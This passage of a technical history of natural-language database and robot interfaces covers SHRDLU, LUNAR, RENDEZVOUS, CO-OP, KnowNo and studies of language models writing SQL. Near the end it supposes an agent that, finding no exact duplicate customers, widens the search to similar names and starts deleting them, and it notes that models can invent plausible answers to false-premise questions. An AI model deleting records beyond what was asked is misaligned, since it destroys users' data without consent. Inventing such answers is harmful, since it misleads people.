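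Winograd planned to have the program choose between a word's senses by the topic of conversation, so that "bank" would mean a financial institution in a discussion of money. He did not implement this because his program had only one topic. His thesis also contains a well-known pair of sentences in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. "They" refers to the councilmen if the reason is that "they feared violence", but to the women if it is that "they advocated revolution". A person needs some knowledge of politics to see this. SHRDLU could leave out such knowledge because it discussed only toy blocks.

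### Petrick's check

In his thesis, Winograd wanted the grammar to be broad enough for the program to understand every reasonable sentence that used only words in its dictionary, even from someone who knew nothing about the system. This standard is close to what Watt meant by habitability. The published dialogue includes nested clauses, comparisons, past tenses and pronouns, and SHRDLU handles nearly all of it correctly, which suggests that the program met Winograd's standard.

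Stanley Petrick, a researcher at IBM, examined this impression in 1976. Tennant quotes his account. Petrick recombined grammatical constructions from the dialogue into different sentences, without adding new words or concepts. He then showed Winograd a list of sentences and asked which ones the program could process. Winograd thought only a few, and Petrick concluded that the program's coverage of English "appears to be spotty".

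The thesis suggests one reason why. The parser accepted more sentences than the semantic programs could interpret. For example, it could analyse many uses of "and", but Winograd had written semantic programs for only a few, and none for two questions joined by "and". A construction that worked in the dialogue could therefore fail in another sentence. Petrick's result is still compatible with Winograd's statement that the dialogue used no "specially included patterns".

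Petrick's check also has weaknesses. It relied on Winograd's opinion of what would happen, although nobody was in a better position to judge. Tennant objects that Petrick did not say how he chose his variations, so nobody could repeat the exercise systematically, and that he looked only at syntax and at whether sentences succeeded or failed. Tennant also considers the reply that real users might never type most of these variations. A system that accepts everything its users say is good enough for them, even if a researcher can find sentences it rejects. But nobody had shown that SHRDLU accepted what ordinary users would say, and a dialogue made up of successes could not show it.

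Even so, Petrick's finding is strong evidence about SHRDLU's linguistic coverage. His sentences stayed within the blocks world, so the program's small conceptual coverage cannot explain the failures.

### Winograd's later criticism

Winograd soon stopped developing SHRDLU and began work on a system based on different principles. In 1986, he and Fernando Flores argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* that programs like SHRDLU do not understand language at all.

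Winograd and Flores object mainly to the list of objects and properties that a program like SHRDLU starts with. A programmer decides in advance what exists in the program's world and which facts about it matter. The program can reason only within those choices and cannot detect when something outside them becomes important. Winograd and Flores argue that people instead interpret words against a background of shared practices and current purposes that nobody can write down completely.

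They illustrate this with someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true, and it might be the right one if the person were looking for sources of damp, but it is useless to someone who is thirsty. No fixed meaning of "water" gives the right answer in both cases. SHRDLU's procedure for "contain", by comparison, gave the same answer whatever the user wanted to do with the box.

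In the book, Winograd and Flores also argue that a computer cannot promise or assert anything, because it cannot take on the obligation to other people that a promise or assertion creates. They wanted designers to build tools that help people communicate and coordinate their work, rather than machines that converse as people do.

One reply is that the first argument applies to hand-written lists, not to computers in general. A language model learns how people use "water" in different situations from a very large amount of text, without a programmer listing the word's meanings. Current models readily infer that someone asking about water in the refrigerator probably wants a drink. This seems to me a good answer to the strongest form of the claim about background knowledge, because a system can acquire much of that knowledge without anyone writing it down.

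The reply does not answer the argument about commitment. If a robot breaks a glass while carrying out a misunderstood command, its owner or manufacturer has to pay for the damage, however well the robot interprets English. Winograd and Flores also accepted that computers work well in areas where people have already agreed on the categories, such as accounting. The blocks world was designed to be such an area, and their criticism is about extending its methods to the rest of life.

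### Robots directed by language models

A robot that takes instructions through a language model can interpret far more wordings than SHRDLU could, but it has to work out from its cameras what is in front of it, and some of its actions are hard to reverse. Researchers have therefore returned to studying when a robot should ask which object a person means.

*Robots That Ask For Help*, by Allen Ren and colleagues (2023), presents a method called KnowNo. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model proposes several possible actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several do, it asks for help.

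Suppose the threshold is 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which to take. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the robot takes the plastic bowl. The threshold does the same job as SHRDLU's `TIMID`, but the designers do not have to guess its value. They choose how often the options above the threshold should include the correct action, such as 85% of the time, and calculate the threshold from example situations with known answers. That rate is guaranteed only if the robot's real tasks resemble the examples.

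Anastasiia Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and similar methods in 2025 with AmbiK, a collection of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. Each pair has an ambiguous instruction and a clear version of the same task, with a written description of the kitchen. The ambiguous instructions are grouped by whether they depend on the person's preferences, common sense or safety. The robot should ask about preferences, such as which of several drinks the person would like, but a competent robot should settle the other two kinds without asking.

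The methods did poorly on this test, but the scores are a weak guide to what current robots can do. AmbiK uses only text, so it did not test whether a robot could recognise the objects, and the models tested are older than those of late 2026. Its distinction between the groups is more useful because it identifies a limit of KnowNo's approach. A low probability shows that the model is unsure, but not whether the model ought to know the missing information or only the user can supply it.

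SHRDLU never faced this problem in the same form. It had a complete record of the scene, so if something was still unclear after it had searched the blocks and the conversation, usually only the user could clarify it.

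## LUNAR, a system that turned geologists' questions into database searches

William Woods and his colleagues at Bolt, Beranek and Newman began building LUNAR in 1970. It answered questions about rocks that the Apollo 11 astronauts had brought back from the Moon, whereas SHRDLU's blocks existed only inside the program. NASA had put chemical analyses of the rocks into a database, but geologists could not easily use it. Woods recalled NASA telling him that each question needed a Fortran programmer who knew the format of the tables, and that it wanted geologists to dial up the computer and ask in the English they would use with a colleague (quoted in Johnson, *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, 1985).

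### What LUNAR hid from its users

The database's main table had 13,000 entries and used its designers' own codes for substances and rock types. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) gives the example "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" To find the answer without LUNAR, a person had to know the name of the file, the names of the fields in each record, and that the database listed aluminium as `AL203` and high-alkali rocks as `TYPEAS`. LUNAR's dictionary of about 3,500 words supplied the codes, and geologists could also call the rocks "volcanics".

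The system's purpose was to hide these details. Woods wanted geologists to be able to choose their wording with "negligible effort", and a geologist who still had to look up `TYPEAS` would have gained little from writing the rest of the request in English.

LUNAR's builders wanted it to find and average measurements, leaving scientists to interpret them. In the project's final report, which Vice quotes, the builders excluded questions that called for judgement, such as whether the Moon has a hot core.

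### Meaning as a procedure

Woods had worked out his method in his 1967 doctoral thesis, with airline schedules as his example. He started from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of truth conditions, the circumstances under which a statement is true, and expressed these conditions as procedures that a computer could run. He called this approach procedural semantics. It defines the meaning of a statement as a procedure that checks whether it is true, and the meaning of a question as a procedure that computes its answer. Winograd treated word meanings in SHRDLU similarly.

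LUNAR had a small procedure for each basic term. The procedure for `CONTAIN` took a sample and a substance and checked whether the database recorded that substance in that sample. Another procedure went through the samples one at a time. LUNAR combined procedures like these to build the meaning of a whole question, so it could answer questions that nobody had planned for. For example, it could count anything it could go through one by one, so "How many minerals are there?" worked without extra programming.

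The method also meant that LUNAR's answers described only the recorded data. To find out whether every sample contained silicon, it checked the samples one by one. Unlike SHRDLU, which had a complete list of its blocks, LUNAR had only the analyses that somebody had entered, so a "no" might mean only that the table recorded no silicon for one of the samples. LUNAR could not use general knowledge either. If a user typed "All samples contain silicon", it tested the claim against the table instead of storing it as a fact.

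LUNAR also could not describe the things it had procedures for. When asked "What is a sample?", it replied with a sample's number, such as S10046, and when asked what S10046 was, it replied "S10046". Woods acknowledged that a person can know what a noun means without being able to list everything it applies to. He required the full list because a program needs it to answer questions.

### One question, step by step

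One of Woods's examples is the question "What is the average aluminum concentration in each of the type c rocks?" Type C rocks are breccias, which are made of broken fragments cemented together.

LUNAR first parsed a sentence into a tree and then applied rules to parts of the tree. One rule applied if the subject was a sample, the verb was "have" or "contain", and the object was a chemical element, oxide or isotope. It placed the subject and object in a template, turning "S10046 contains silicon" into `(CONTAIN S10046 SI02)`.

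"Every sample contains silicon" needs an extra step because there is no single sample to put in the template. LUNAR put a variable, `X`, in that position and passed a separate instruction up the tree, where it was wrapped around the finished clause. This instruction, which Woods compared to a collar, made LUNAR go through all the samples.

For the question about aluminium, the rules produced this query:

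```
(FOR EVERY X / (SEQ TYPECS) : T ;
   (FOR THE Y / (AVERAGE Z / (DATALINE X OVERALL AL203)) : T ;
      (PRINTOUT Y)))
```

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `FOR EVERY X / (SEQ TYPECS)` | Goes through the list of type C rocks and calls the current one `X` |
| `: T` | Leaves room for a further condition, such as "that contain titanium"; `T` means there is none |
| `DATALINE X OVERALL AL203` | Finds the aluminium measurements for rock `X` as a whole |
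| `AVERAGE Z` | Averages those measurements, calling each one `Z` |
| `FOR THE Y` | Calls the single result `Y` |
| `PRINTOUT Y` | Prints it |

Although the word "each" comes late in the question, LUNAR put the instruction it produced first and outermost in the query, because the system had to select a rock before it could compute that rock's average.

If `PRINTOUT` had printed only the value of `Y`, the geologist would have received a column of percentages with no sign of which rock each belonged to. LUNAR therefore checked whether a value depended on another variable in the query. Here it depended on `X`, so the output included the rock's number:

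```
S10018   12.48 PCT
S10019   12.80 PCT
S10021   12.82 PCT
```

### When the order changes the answer

Woods contrasts two questions about silicon that differ by little more than one word. To answer "What is the average concentration of silicon in each breccia?", LUNAR takes each breccia in turn and averages its measurements, which gives a separate figure for each rock. To answer "What is the average concentration of silicon in breccias?", it collects the measurements from all the breccias and then averages them, which gives a single figure.

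Suppose the table contains only two breccias. Laboratories have measured the silicon in the first breccia three times, finding 19%, 20% and 21%, and in the second once, finding 24%.

- With "in each breccia", the answers are 20% for the first rock and 24% for the second.
- With "in breccias", the answer is (19 + 20 + 21 + 24) ÷ 4 = 21%.

A geologist might have expected the answer to the second question to be 22%, the average of the two rocks' averages. LUNAR's query averages all the individual measurements together, so a rock measured more often counts for more. Either method may be reasonable, but the geologist could not tell from the reply "21%" which one LUNAR used.

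The word "each" settled the order here, and a plural such as "breccias" settled it the other way. Woods found "every breccia" and "all breccias" less clear, with a slight preference for a single average. Where nothing else decided the order, LUNAR used the common rule of thumb and followed the order of the words in the sentence. It therefore took "Every sample contains some element" to allow a different element in each sample:

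```
(FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ;
   (FOR SOME Y / ELEMENT ; (CONTAIN X Y)))
```

Swapping the two `FOR` instructions gives the reading on which a single element occurs in all the samples.

### The 1971 demonstration

Woods's group had a first version running in six months and took it to the second annual Lunar Science Conference in January 1971. LUNAR was available there for an hour or two a day over about three days, and geologists made 111 requests.

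| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and answered correctly | 78% | 87 |
| Failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary | 12% | 13 |
| Failed in parsing or interpretation | 10% | 11 |

People often quote a success rate of 90%, the sum of the first two figures. Johnson does too, and explains that the programmers quickly corrected the clerical errors. That figure is a fair estimate of how many of these requests LUNAR's grammar and rules could handle once the dictionary was right. But the geologists at the conference got answers to only 78% of their requests, and new users would probably have found more faulty entries in the 3,500-word dictionary.

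Tennant calls the result "an impressive record" but raises several objections. The organisers screened out questions with comparatives, such as "more than", which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions that went beyond the database. Many visitors asked their questions before anyone could tell them what the database contained. Nobody reported how many questions were screened out. If there had been 30, for example, LUNAR would have answered 87 out of 141, or 62%.

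The geologists also had a typist enter their requests. Tennant cites the project's 1972 report for this, although Vice reports that the geologists typed their own. Woods says that the requests went in exactly as the geologists asked them, but speech has no spelling mistakes, punctuation or abbreviations. One published request contains "K / RB RATIOS", and Tennant asks how the geologist phrased it aloud and whether LUNAR would have accepted "K-RB RATIOS". He also suspects that having a typist affected how people used pronouns. None of the 22 requests in the 1972 report contains a pronoun that refers back to an earlier request, although LUNAR could handle some pronouns of this kind.

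The screening had removed most of the requests that would have tested conceptual coverage, so the demonstration mainly tested linguistic coverage. It is still good evidence of linguistic coverage, because the geologists had no instructions on phrasing and LUNAR interpreted most of what they asked. Petrick, who doubted SHRDLU's coverage, wrote in 1976 that LUNAR was the only question-answering system that anyone had tried to evaluate on how well it met its users' needs.

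Woods said that the figures needed "several grains of salt". Geologists already knew what sort of information a database of rocks would contain. A psychology student who tried LUNAR had to ask five questions before he found one it could interpret. His first was "What is the average weight of all your samples?" The grammar did not include "all your", the database held no weights, and LUNAR had no way to represent ownership. Rewording could have solved only the first problem. Woods later wrote that LUNAR was never fully tested in everyday use, so nobody knows how well geologists would have learned its limits.

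### What a readable query offers

A database interface can give a wrong answer because it misinterpreted the question or because of a later problem, such as incorrect data. The answer alone rarely shows which. LUNAR's formal query recorded exactly how the program had interpreted the question, so someone who could read the query could check whether the interpretation was wrong.

Suppose nine samples out of ten contain silicon, and a user types "Every sample does not contain silicon" to check that at least one lacks it. LUNAR tests the sentence and finds it false. The query shows why:

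```
(FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ; (NOT (CONTAIN X SI02)))
```

`NOT` is inside the `FOR` instruction, so LUNAR tested whether all ten samples lack silicon. The user meant to ask whether at least one of them does, which requires `NOT` outside `FOR`. The measurements are correct, but LUNAR translated the question incorrectly.

A programmer could trace this mistake further, to the rule that had placed `NOT` there. Woods had chosen that rule deliberately. With a second rule for the other reading, LUNAR would have found both readings and asked the user to choose. He left it out of the demonstration version because users could express the other meaning with "Not every sample contains silicon". This spared them some clarification dialogues, but anyone who phrased the request differently could be misinterpreted.

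LUNAR sometimes failed to produce a formal query. If a request contained an unknown word, LUNAR named the word and let the user change it. If it knew all the words but could not parse the sentence, it reported only that the parse had failed. It recorded how far each parsing attempt got, but the attempt that went furthest was a poor guide to the problem, because the parser had often gone wrong much earlier.

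The larger limitation is that geologists could not be expected to read the queries, because these used the codes that LUNAR had spared them from learning. They might miss, for example, that the code for aluminium resembles Al₂O₃, the formula for aluminium oxide. Geologists customarily report the aluminium in a rock as oxide. If the database followed this custom, a figure of 12.48% was the amount of oxide, and the aluminium itself made up only about 6.6% of the rock. A geologist would probably have known this without seeing the query, but the psychology student probably would not.

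Checking a query properly took knowledge of both the notation and the subject. A programmer might see that LUNAR had pooled the silicon measurements but not realise that a geologist wanted each rock to count equally. The geologist would know this but could not read the notation to see what LUNAR had done. Later systems restated the query in English before running it so that such users could check it.

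### Checking queries that language models write

Language models now translate questions into SQL queries, which are still formal queries that a person can read, but recent research suggests that being able to read them is not enough.

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reports a test with 20 people who already knew SQL. Some used an interface in which a language model wrote the queries, while others wrote their own in Snowflake, a commercial data platform. Those who used the model took about 31% less time per query but got only 55 of 120 queries right (46%), compared with 77 of 120 (64%) for those who wrote their own.

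With so few participants, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39 percentage points worse with the model to 2 points better. Still, more than half of the answers were wrong, although the participants could read the queries. The screen showed no warning when a query ran normally but answered the wrong question, so they could find such a mistake only by comparing the query with the question.

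In the 11 sessions with usable recordings of participants thinking aloud, those with the model concentrated on checking its queries and often left it to find the relevant tables, especially in easier tasks. Those without it explored the tables themselves and wrote the SQL from scratch. This difference may help to explain the errors, because someone who has searched the tables for the right column is more likely to notice when a query uses the wrong one. Like LUNAR, the model saved its users the work of exploring the tables and writing queries, but they may have needed what they would have learned by doing it.

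People also differ in how much of the checking they hand over. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed 16 people with varying knowledge of SQL as they looked for faults in complex queries, with and without a language model. The participants trusted the model, but some delegated much more of the debugging to it than others. The researchers had found in initial tests that the models could already do this work, so delegating it was often sensible. They recommend tools that let people choose how much to automate, including very little. This qualitative study is better evidence of how people divide the work than of how many mistakes they miss.

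A model can find faults in SQL that a person would overlook, but it cannot always determine which of two valid queries the person wanted. In the silicon example, both ways of averaging are valid SQL, and only the geologist can say whether each rock should count equally. Asking the model to explain its query may help, but an explanation based on the same misreading can sound just as convincing as a correct one.

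Mistakes are also harder to trace to their source in a language model than they were in LUNAR. When LUNAR misplaced a `NOT`, Woods could find the rule responsible and change it for every later question. A language model has no such rule to edit. Its user can correct the query or reword the request, but the model may make the same mistake on the next question.

Users can check a query without knowing SQL by running it on a few rows for which they can work out the right answer by hand. With the four silicon measurements above, a result of 21% would show that the query had pooled the measurements, and 22% that it had given the two rocks equal weight. This check catches only mistakes that change the result for those rows. If laboratories had measured both rocks the same number of times, the two methods would have given the same answer.

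## RENDEZVOUS and CO-OP, systems that questioned and corrected their users

LUNAR recorded its interpretation of each question as a query that most geologists could not read. RENDEZVOUS, which E. F. Codd and his colleagues built at IBM in the 1970s, restated each query in English and searched the database only after the user approved the restatement. CO-OP, which S. Jerrold Kaplan developed at the University of Pennsylvania, dealt with questions that rest on a mistaken belief about the data. A system can interpret such a question as the user meant it and still mislead them with a correct answer.

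### Agreeing on a query before running it

Codd, who invented the relational model, wanted databases to serve "casual users", people who use one too rarely to learn a query language. He set out his plan in *Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User* (1974), which jpmonteiro quotes in the blog post *Codd's Dream*. Codd told designers not to assume these users would remember anything from earlier sessions.

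This requirement was demanding because, if users remember nothing, the system has to find and repair every misunderstanding within a single conversation. Watt, by contrast, had expected users to build on sentences that had worked before. Koutrika (2024), in *Natural Language Data Interfaces*, adds that RENDEZVOUS was meant to work even for people who knew little about what the database contained. Codd, Arnold and colleagues (1978), in *RENDEZVOUS Version 1*, called the first version a "query formulation system", which fits because most of the conversation came before the search.

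This invented example follows a request through the stages of Codd's design. The database lists each supplier's city and the city where the company stores each part. The user types "Which parts can I get from Rome?"

1. The system interprets as much of the request as it can. It recognises "parts" and finds that Rome is a city.
2. It asks about the rest. Rome could be where the company stores the part or where the supplier is, so the system asks which one the user means. The user types "whoever sells it is there".
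3. If it cannot interpret the reply, it falls back on a menu. Its dictionary does not contain "sells", so it lists the two possibilities and the user types the number of the second.
4. It restates the whole query in English, for instance as "Print the name of every part supplied by a supplier located in Rome".
5. It searches the database once the user approves the restatement.

The menu keeps the conversation from getting stuck. A reply in free English can fail in the same way as the original request, but a user who types a number stays within the language the system accepts. The menu can list only what the system can represent, so it does not help someone who wants the price of a part if the database holds no prices.

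In this example, the user has to type four messages before seeing any data. LUNAR would have answered the request directly. Even when nothing is unclear, the user has to type both a request and an approval, so someone with 20 simple questions has to approve 20 restatements.

In *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* (1978), Shneiderman objected to this kind of burden in natural language interfaces generally. He thought the ambiguities of English would drive developers to build "long and tedious clarification dialogs", which even people who chose their words carefully would have to go through. He also argued that learning a precise query language teaches people what sort of questions a database can answer. This is a good argument for teaching a query language to people who use a database every day, but Codd was designing for people who would never take a course in one.

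### What a restatement can catch

The extra messages give users a chance to stop a misinterpretation before it produces an answer. LUNAR interpreted "Every sample does not contain silicon" to mean that all the samples lack silicon. A restatement such as "Is it true that no sample contains silicon?" would have let the geologist see the problem without knowing the query notation. ASK and DWIM also displayed their interpretations but went ahead without waiting for a reply.

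A restatement in English can be ambiguous in the same way as the request. Suppose a geologist asks for the average concentration of silicon in breccias and the system restates this as "Print the average silicon concentration of the breccias". The geologist will approve it without knowing whether each rock or each measurement counts equally. A useful restatement has to spell out the choice, for example as "Print the average of all silicon measurements made on breccias". The designer therefore has to know in advance which differences between queries users are likely to care about.

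In *Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases*, Sparck Jones (1988) wrote that misinterpretation due to ambiguity had an "adequate conventional solution", which was to show the user either the formal query or an English paraphrase. That seems too optimistic, because it relies on users correctly understanding what they approve. Being able to read the queries did not protect the SQL users in the 2025 experiment, and in tests of early interfaces some users could not follow the restatements.

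Unlike most sample dialogues of the period, the published dialogues with RENDEZVOUS included inputs that the system could not accept. Tennant thought Codd and his colleagues had included these to demonstrate the clarification dialogues, and that the language component was mainly a way of getting to them. The published dialogues are evidence that RENDEZVOUS could recover from a failure, but they do not show how often ordinary users would have needed it to, or how many would have given up first.

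### True answers that mislead

Restatement cannot help when the system has understood the question and the user is wrong about the data. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) gives an invented example. A user asks a typical system which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and it prints "Nil", meaning an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and it answers no. The user asks how many people passed, and it answers zero. The user finally asks whether the university gave the course that term, and the answer is no.

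All four answers are correct, but a user who stopped after the second would probably have concluded that the whole class had passed. RENDEZVOUS would not have prevented this, because it would have restated the first question as a request for students with an F in CIS500 in spring 1977, and the user, who wanted to know just that, would have approved it.

Kaplan explains the problem through a convention of cooperative conversation. People normally ask a question only if, as far as they know, it has more than one possible answer, so the question reveals some of what they believe. If the listener knows one of those beliefs is false and doesn't say so, the silence seems to confirm it. Kaplan calls this "stonewalling". He argues that people will expect a system that converses in English to follow the same conventions as a person.

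He distinguishes two kinds of belief by looking at a question's direct answers and what each one entails, that is, what must be true if the answer is true:

- A question presupposes something if every direct answer entails it.
- A question presumes something if every direct answer entails it, with at most one exception.

| Question | Belief | Which answers entail it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson? | John takes weekly piano lessons | Every day of the week | Presupposition |
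| Did Sandy pass the prelims? | Sandy took the prelims | "Yes", but not "No" | Presumption only |

On these definitions, every presupposition is also a presumption. If John takes no lessons, no day of the week is a correct answer, so the person answering has to say something else. But if Sandy never took the exams, "No" is correct. Someone who knew Sandy had not taken them would already know the answer and would have no reason to ask. A program that only has to give correct answers can therefore say "No" without mentioning the asker's mistake.

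Kaplan acknowledged that he had simplified the linguistic concept of presupposition. Linguists normally also require the presupposed belief to hold when the answer is negated, but he left this condition out because a cooperative system should not give false answers.

### Finding the mistaken belief

CO-OP looked for a mistaken belief only when a search returned nothing. Kaplan's example is "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" CO-OP represented this question as a diagram of four sets joined in a chain: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. Each link stood for a relation in the sentence, such as the one between students and their grades. CO-OP answered by looking for combinations of records that satisfied every link.

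If there were none, CO-OP tested smaller pieces of the chain. Each unbroken piece was itself a valid query, and the user had presumed that each one would find something. Suppose the university has a linguistics department but offers no linguistics courses:

| Piece of the question | Does the database contain any? |
|---|---|
| Students | Yes |
| Fs | Yes |
| Courses | Yes |
| Linguistics | Yes |
| Students who got Fs | Yes |
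| Fs in courses | Yes |
| Linguistics courses | **No** |
| Students who got Fs in courses | Yes |
| Fs in linguistics courses | **No** |

Two pieces of the question fail. CO-OP chose the smaller one, because it explains the failure of the larger, and replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses." From this the user learns that nobody got an F, and why. If the courses had existed and everybody had passed, "Fs in linguistics courses" would have been the smallest piece to fail, and the reply would have mentioned the grades.

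A chain of *n* sets has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − 1 such pieces, which is 9 for four sets and 20 for six. CO-OP ran these extra searches only when the original query failed. Producing the reply took little extra programming because CO-OP already had a component for paraphrasing questions.

The program had no rule about universities, such as that students can fail only courses that exist. It used the structure of the sentence to choose which pieces to test, then checked the database to see which were empty. Kaplan calls this a language-driven inference. In another of his examples, "John doesn't know that the Beatles broke up", a program can conclude from the verb "know" that the Beatles did break up, even if it contains no information about bands. To move CO-OP to another subject, its builders still had to supply a dictionary that connected words to the new database, but they did not have to change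 the procedure for finding mistaken beliefs.

Kaplan demonstrated a pilot version on a real database that the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado used to track its computer users, their projects and their sponsors. He posed as the head of a computer science department looking for research money. When he asked who sponsored active projects in mass storage, CO-OP replied that it did not know of any projects in that field. This was more useful than saying that it knew of no sponsors, because it showed the user that he should try another field.

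Later in the session, the user asked what NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods. CO-OP found no mistaken belief to correct. It answered that there was nothing, then listed everything NASA Headquarters did sponsor, in case that helped. This session has the same weakness as SHRDLU's dialogue, because the person asking the questions had built the program.

### What the check missed

Some mistaken beliefs do not produce an empty result. Suppose the user asks which students got no Fs in linguistics courses. If there are no linguistics courses, the literal answer is every student. The list is long and looks plausible, and a check that runs only on empty results misses the mistake.

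In a milder case from the demonstration, the user asked for "the contact" at NASA Headquarters, although each project had a different contact. CO-OP printed the whole list without comment. The user could see from the list that there was more than one contact, so an explicit correction would have added little.

Sparck Jones also objects that the user may have to wait for a large search before learning that the question was defective. She accepts that this is unavoidable, because the system has to look at the data to discover that something is missing. Kaplan's design at least avoids this delay for users whose questions succeed.

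A larger group of mistakes stops a request before the database is searched. Sparck Jones imagines a user asking "Does Jones supply bronze screws?" of a database that records the colours and weights of parts but not their materials. A good reply would explain this, but to write it a system needs to know that bronze is a material and that material, like colour and weight, is a property of parts. Neither the question nor the stored records provide that information. Kaplan's method finds things missing from the database's existing categories, but this user needs to be told that the database has no category for material.

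Shneiderman's own experiment suggests that the second kind of mistake is common. People who asked questions in natural language produced about as many valid queries as people who used an artificial query language, but significantly more that the database could not answer. If most such questions ask for information the database was never designed to hold, CO-OP's check would help with few of them. Kaplan claimed only that it covered "a significant class of presumptions", and his single demonstration is not enough to estimate how large that class is in ordinary use.

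CO-OP treated an empty result as proof that something did not exist, but it replied "I don't know of any", which would still be true if someone had forgotten to enter the linguistics courses. LUNAR's plain "no" gave users no such hint that the records might be incomplete.

### When to ask and when to guess

An empty result can have different causes. Sparck Jones points out that a user who asks about a supplier called "Jons" may have misspelled "Jones" or may wrongly think that a supplier called Jons exists. DWIM would have corrected the spelling. Under CO-OP's method, the system would report that it had no record of a supplier called Jons and leave the user to work out why. Under RENDEZVOUS's method, it would ask the user a question to find out.

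Reporting which part of a request had no matches is often the best of these options, because the user doesn't have to reply and the system changes nothing. In the `delete *$` story, the system could correctly have replied that there were no backup files, and the user would not have lost the files on his disk.

Sparck Jones recommends a conservative approach. An apparently obvious correction may be wrong because the system has too little knowledge, or it may be one of several equally likely corrections. She therefore thinks the system has to involve the user, "however tedious" this is, but she also says no rule for choosing between strategies suits every setting.

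The right choice depends on how long a question takes to answer, how likely the guess is to be wrong, and what a wrong guess costs. If *c* is the cost of asking, *p* is the chance that the best guess is wrong, and *L* is the average loss from a wrong guess, asking is better when

*p* × *L* > *c*

The figures in this example are invented for this report. Answering a clarifying question takes the user 15 seconds and always resolves the ambiguity. A user who notices a wrong answer loses 60 seconds rewording the request. If users notice every wrong answer, guessing takes less time on average than asking as long as the system is wrong less than 25% of the time, because 0.25 × 60 = 15.

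If users miss a quarter of the wrong answers, and each missed one later wastes 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) of their time, the average loss per wrong answer becomes 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 1,800 = 495 seconds. The system should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 3%.

The system could also guess and print a restatement next to the answer, without waiting for approval. If the restatement takes 3 seconds to read and reduces the share of wrong answers that users miss to 5%, the average loss from a wrong guess falls to 147 seconds. The table gives the expected cost per request in seconds:

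| Chance that the guess is wrong | Ask first | Guess silently | Guess and show a restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | **15** | 99 | 32 |
| 5% | 15 | 25 | **10** |
| 0.5% | 15 | **2.5** | 3.7 |

RENDEZVOUS required the user's approval in all of these situations. On these figures, asking for approval is sensible when an interpretation is doubtful but wasteful when it is almost certainly right. A designer who expected casual users to miss many wrong answers, as Codd might well have, could still prefer to ask every time.

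The calculation somewhat overstates the value of asking. It assumes that people read every question with the same care, but they get used to accepting defaults, as Durham and colleagues warned. Each unnecessary question makes the next one less likely to catch an error. The system also needs a reasonable estimate of *p*, and early interfaces had little to base one on except scores their programmers had chosen by hand, such as the 200 points in SHRDLU's dictionary.

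A question that goes wrong mostly wastes the user's time, but a command that goes wrong can also leave unwanted changes. The later program PIQUE handled this problem partly by asking users to choose between side effects.

### The same choices for language models

Many later database interfaces relied more on guessing. Koutrika describes systems built after 2000 that produced several interpretations of a request, scored them, and ran only the highest-ranked ones. The neural systems that became common after 2017 learn to predict the most probable SQL query. A system can use a ranking to choose which interpretation to try first, but it still needs a separate rule for when to stop and ask the user.

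Another option, which language models have made much easier, is to cover more than one interpretation in a single answer. Koutrika gives the example "Are Brad and Angelina married?", which may or may not mean married to each other. If each is married to someone else, a model can include that in its answer, which prevents a misunderstanding under either reading. Parlance similarly printed separate and combined salary figures, but its programmers had to provide for that case. A model's answer can also begin with the assumptions behind it, as in the last column of the table.

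When a language model writes both the SQL and the explanation, it may explain one interpretation of the request and write SQL for another. Its explanation is therefore less dependable than a restatement that a program derives from the query itself. Developers can reduce this risk by having the model explain the finished query without giving it the original request. The model then has only the query to describe, and the user can compare the explanation with what they asked for.

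For most actions, an assistant cannot cover both readings of an ambiguous request. If a user asks it to cancel "the meeting with Sam" and there are two such meetings, it cannot cancel both and explain the difference afterwards. It has to choose one or ask, and the AmbiK tests suggest that deciding when to ask is hard to automate, at least with the older models tested.

Kaplan's check still works for a model that searches a database. When a query returns nothing, ordinary software can remove conditions from the query one at a time, run the shorter queries, and give the results to the model before it replies. The model does not have to detect the problem itself.

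When a model answers from what it learned in training, there is no empty result to trigger such a check. If someone asks why a town closed its library in 1987, when the library never closed, the model can give a plausible answer, such as budget cuts, a fire or a move to a new building, without looking anything up. Each of these answers entails that the library closed, so the closure is a presupposition by Kaplan's definition, and no direct answer is correct. His definition identifies what to look up, but the system has to look it up before it starts answering.

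Commands carry presumptions too. A request to remove the duplicate customers from a table presumes that there are some. If an agent finds no exact duplicates, it could widen the search to customers with similar names and start deleting those. If it instead reports that there are no exact duplicates, the user can read that in a few seconds and decide whether they meant similar names.

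## PLANES and LADDER, tested on people who had not built them

Kaplan played the user himself when he demonstrated CO-OP, but in the late 1970s two database interfaces for the US Navy were tested on people who had not built them. PLANES, from the University of Illinois, covered aircraft, and SRI's LADDER covered ships. LADDER's databases were on computers connected by the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. Miller, Hershman and Kelly tested LADDER for the Navy in 1978. Harry Tennant, then a doctoral student at Illinois, later tested PLANES on 14 people who knew about aircraft but not about the program.

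### How PLANES read a question

The Navy's maintenance database held about a trillion bits and grew by the equivalent of 100 magnetic tapes a year. PLANES used a small part of it, covering a few dozen aircraft. Waltz, Finin and colleagues, who built PLANES, wrote in their 1976 progress report, *The PLANES System*, that they wanted people who could not program to get information from the database "with no prior training or experience".

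They expected these users to type clipped and ungrammatical requests, so PLANES mostly ignored the grammar of the sentence. It handled "How many A7's flew three or more catapult flights in May, 1971?" as follows:

1. It scanned the sentence from left to right for phrases that it recognised. Here it found a question word, a type of aircraft, a verb, a number of flights and a period of time.
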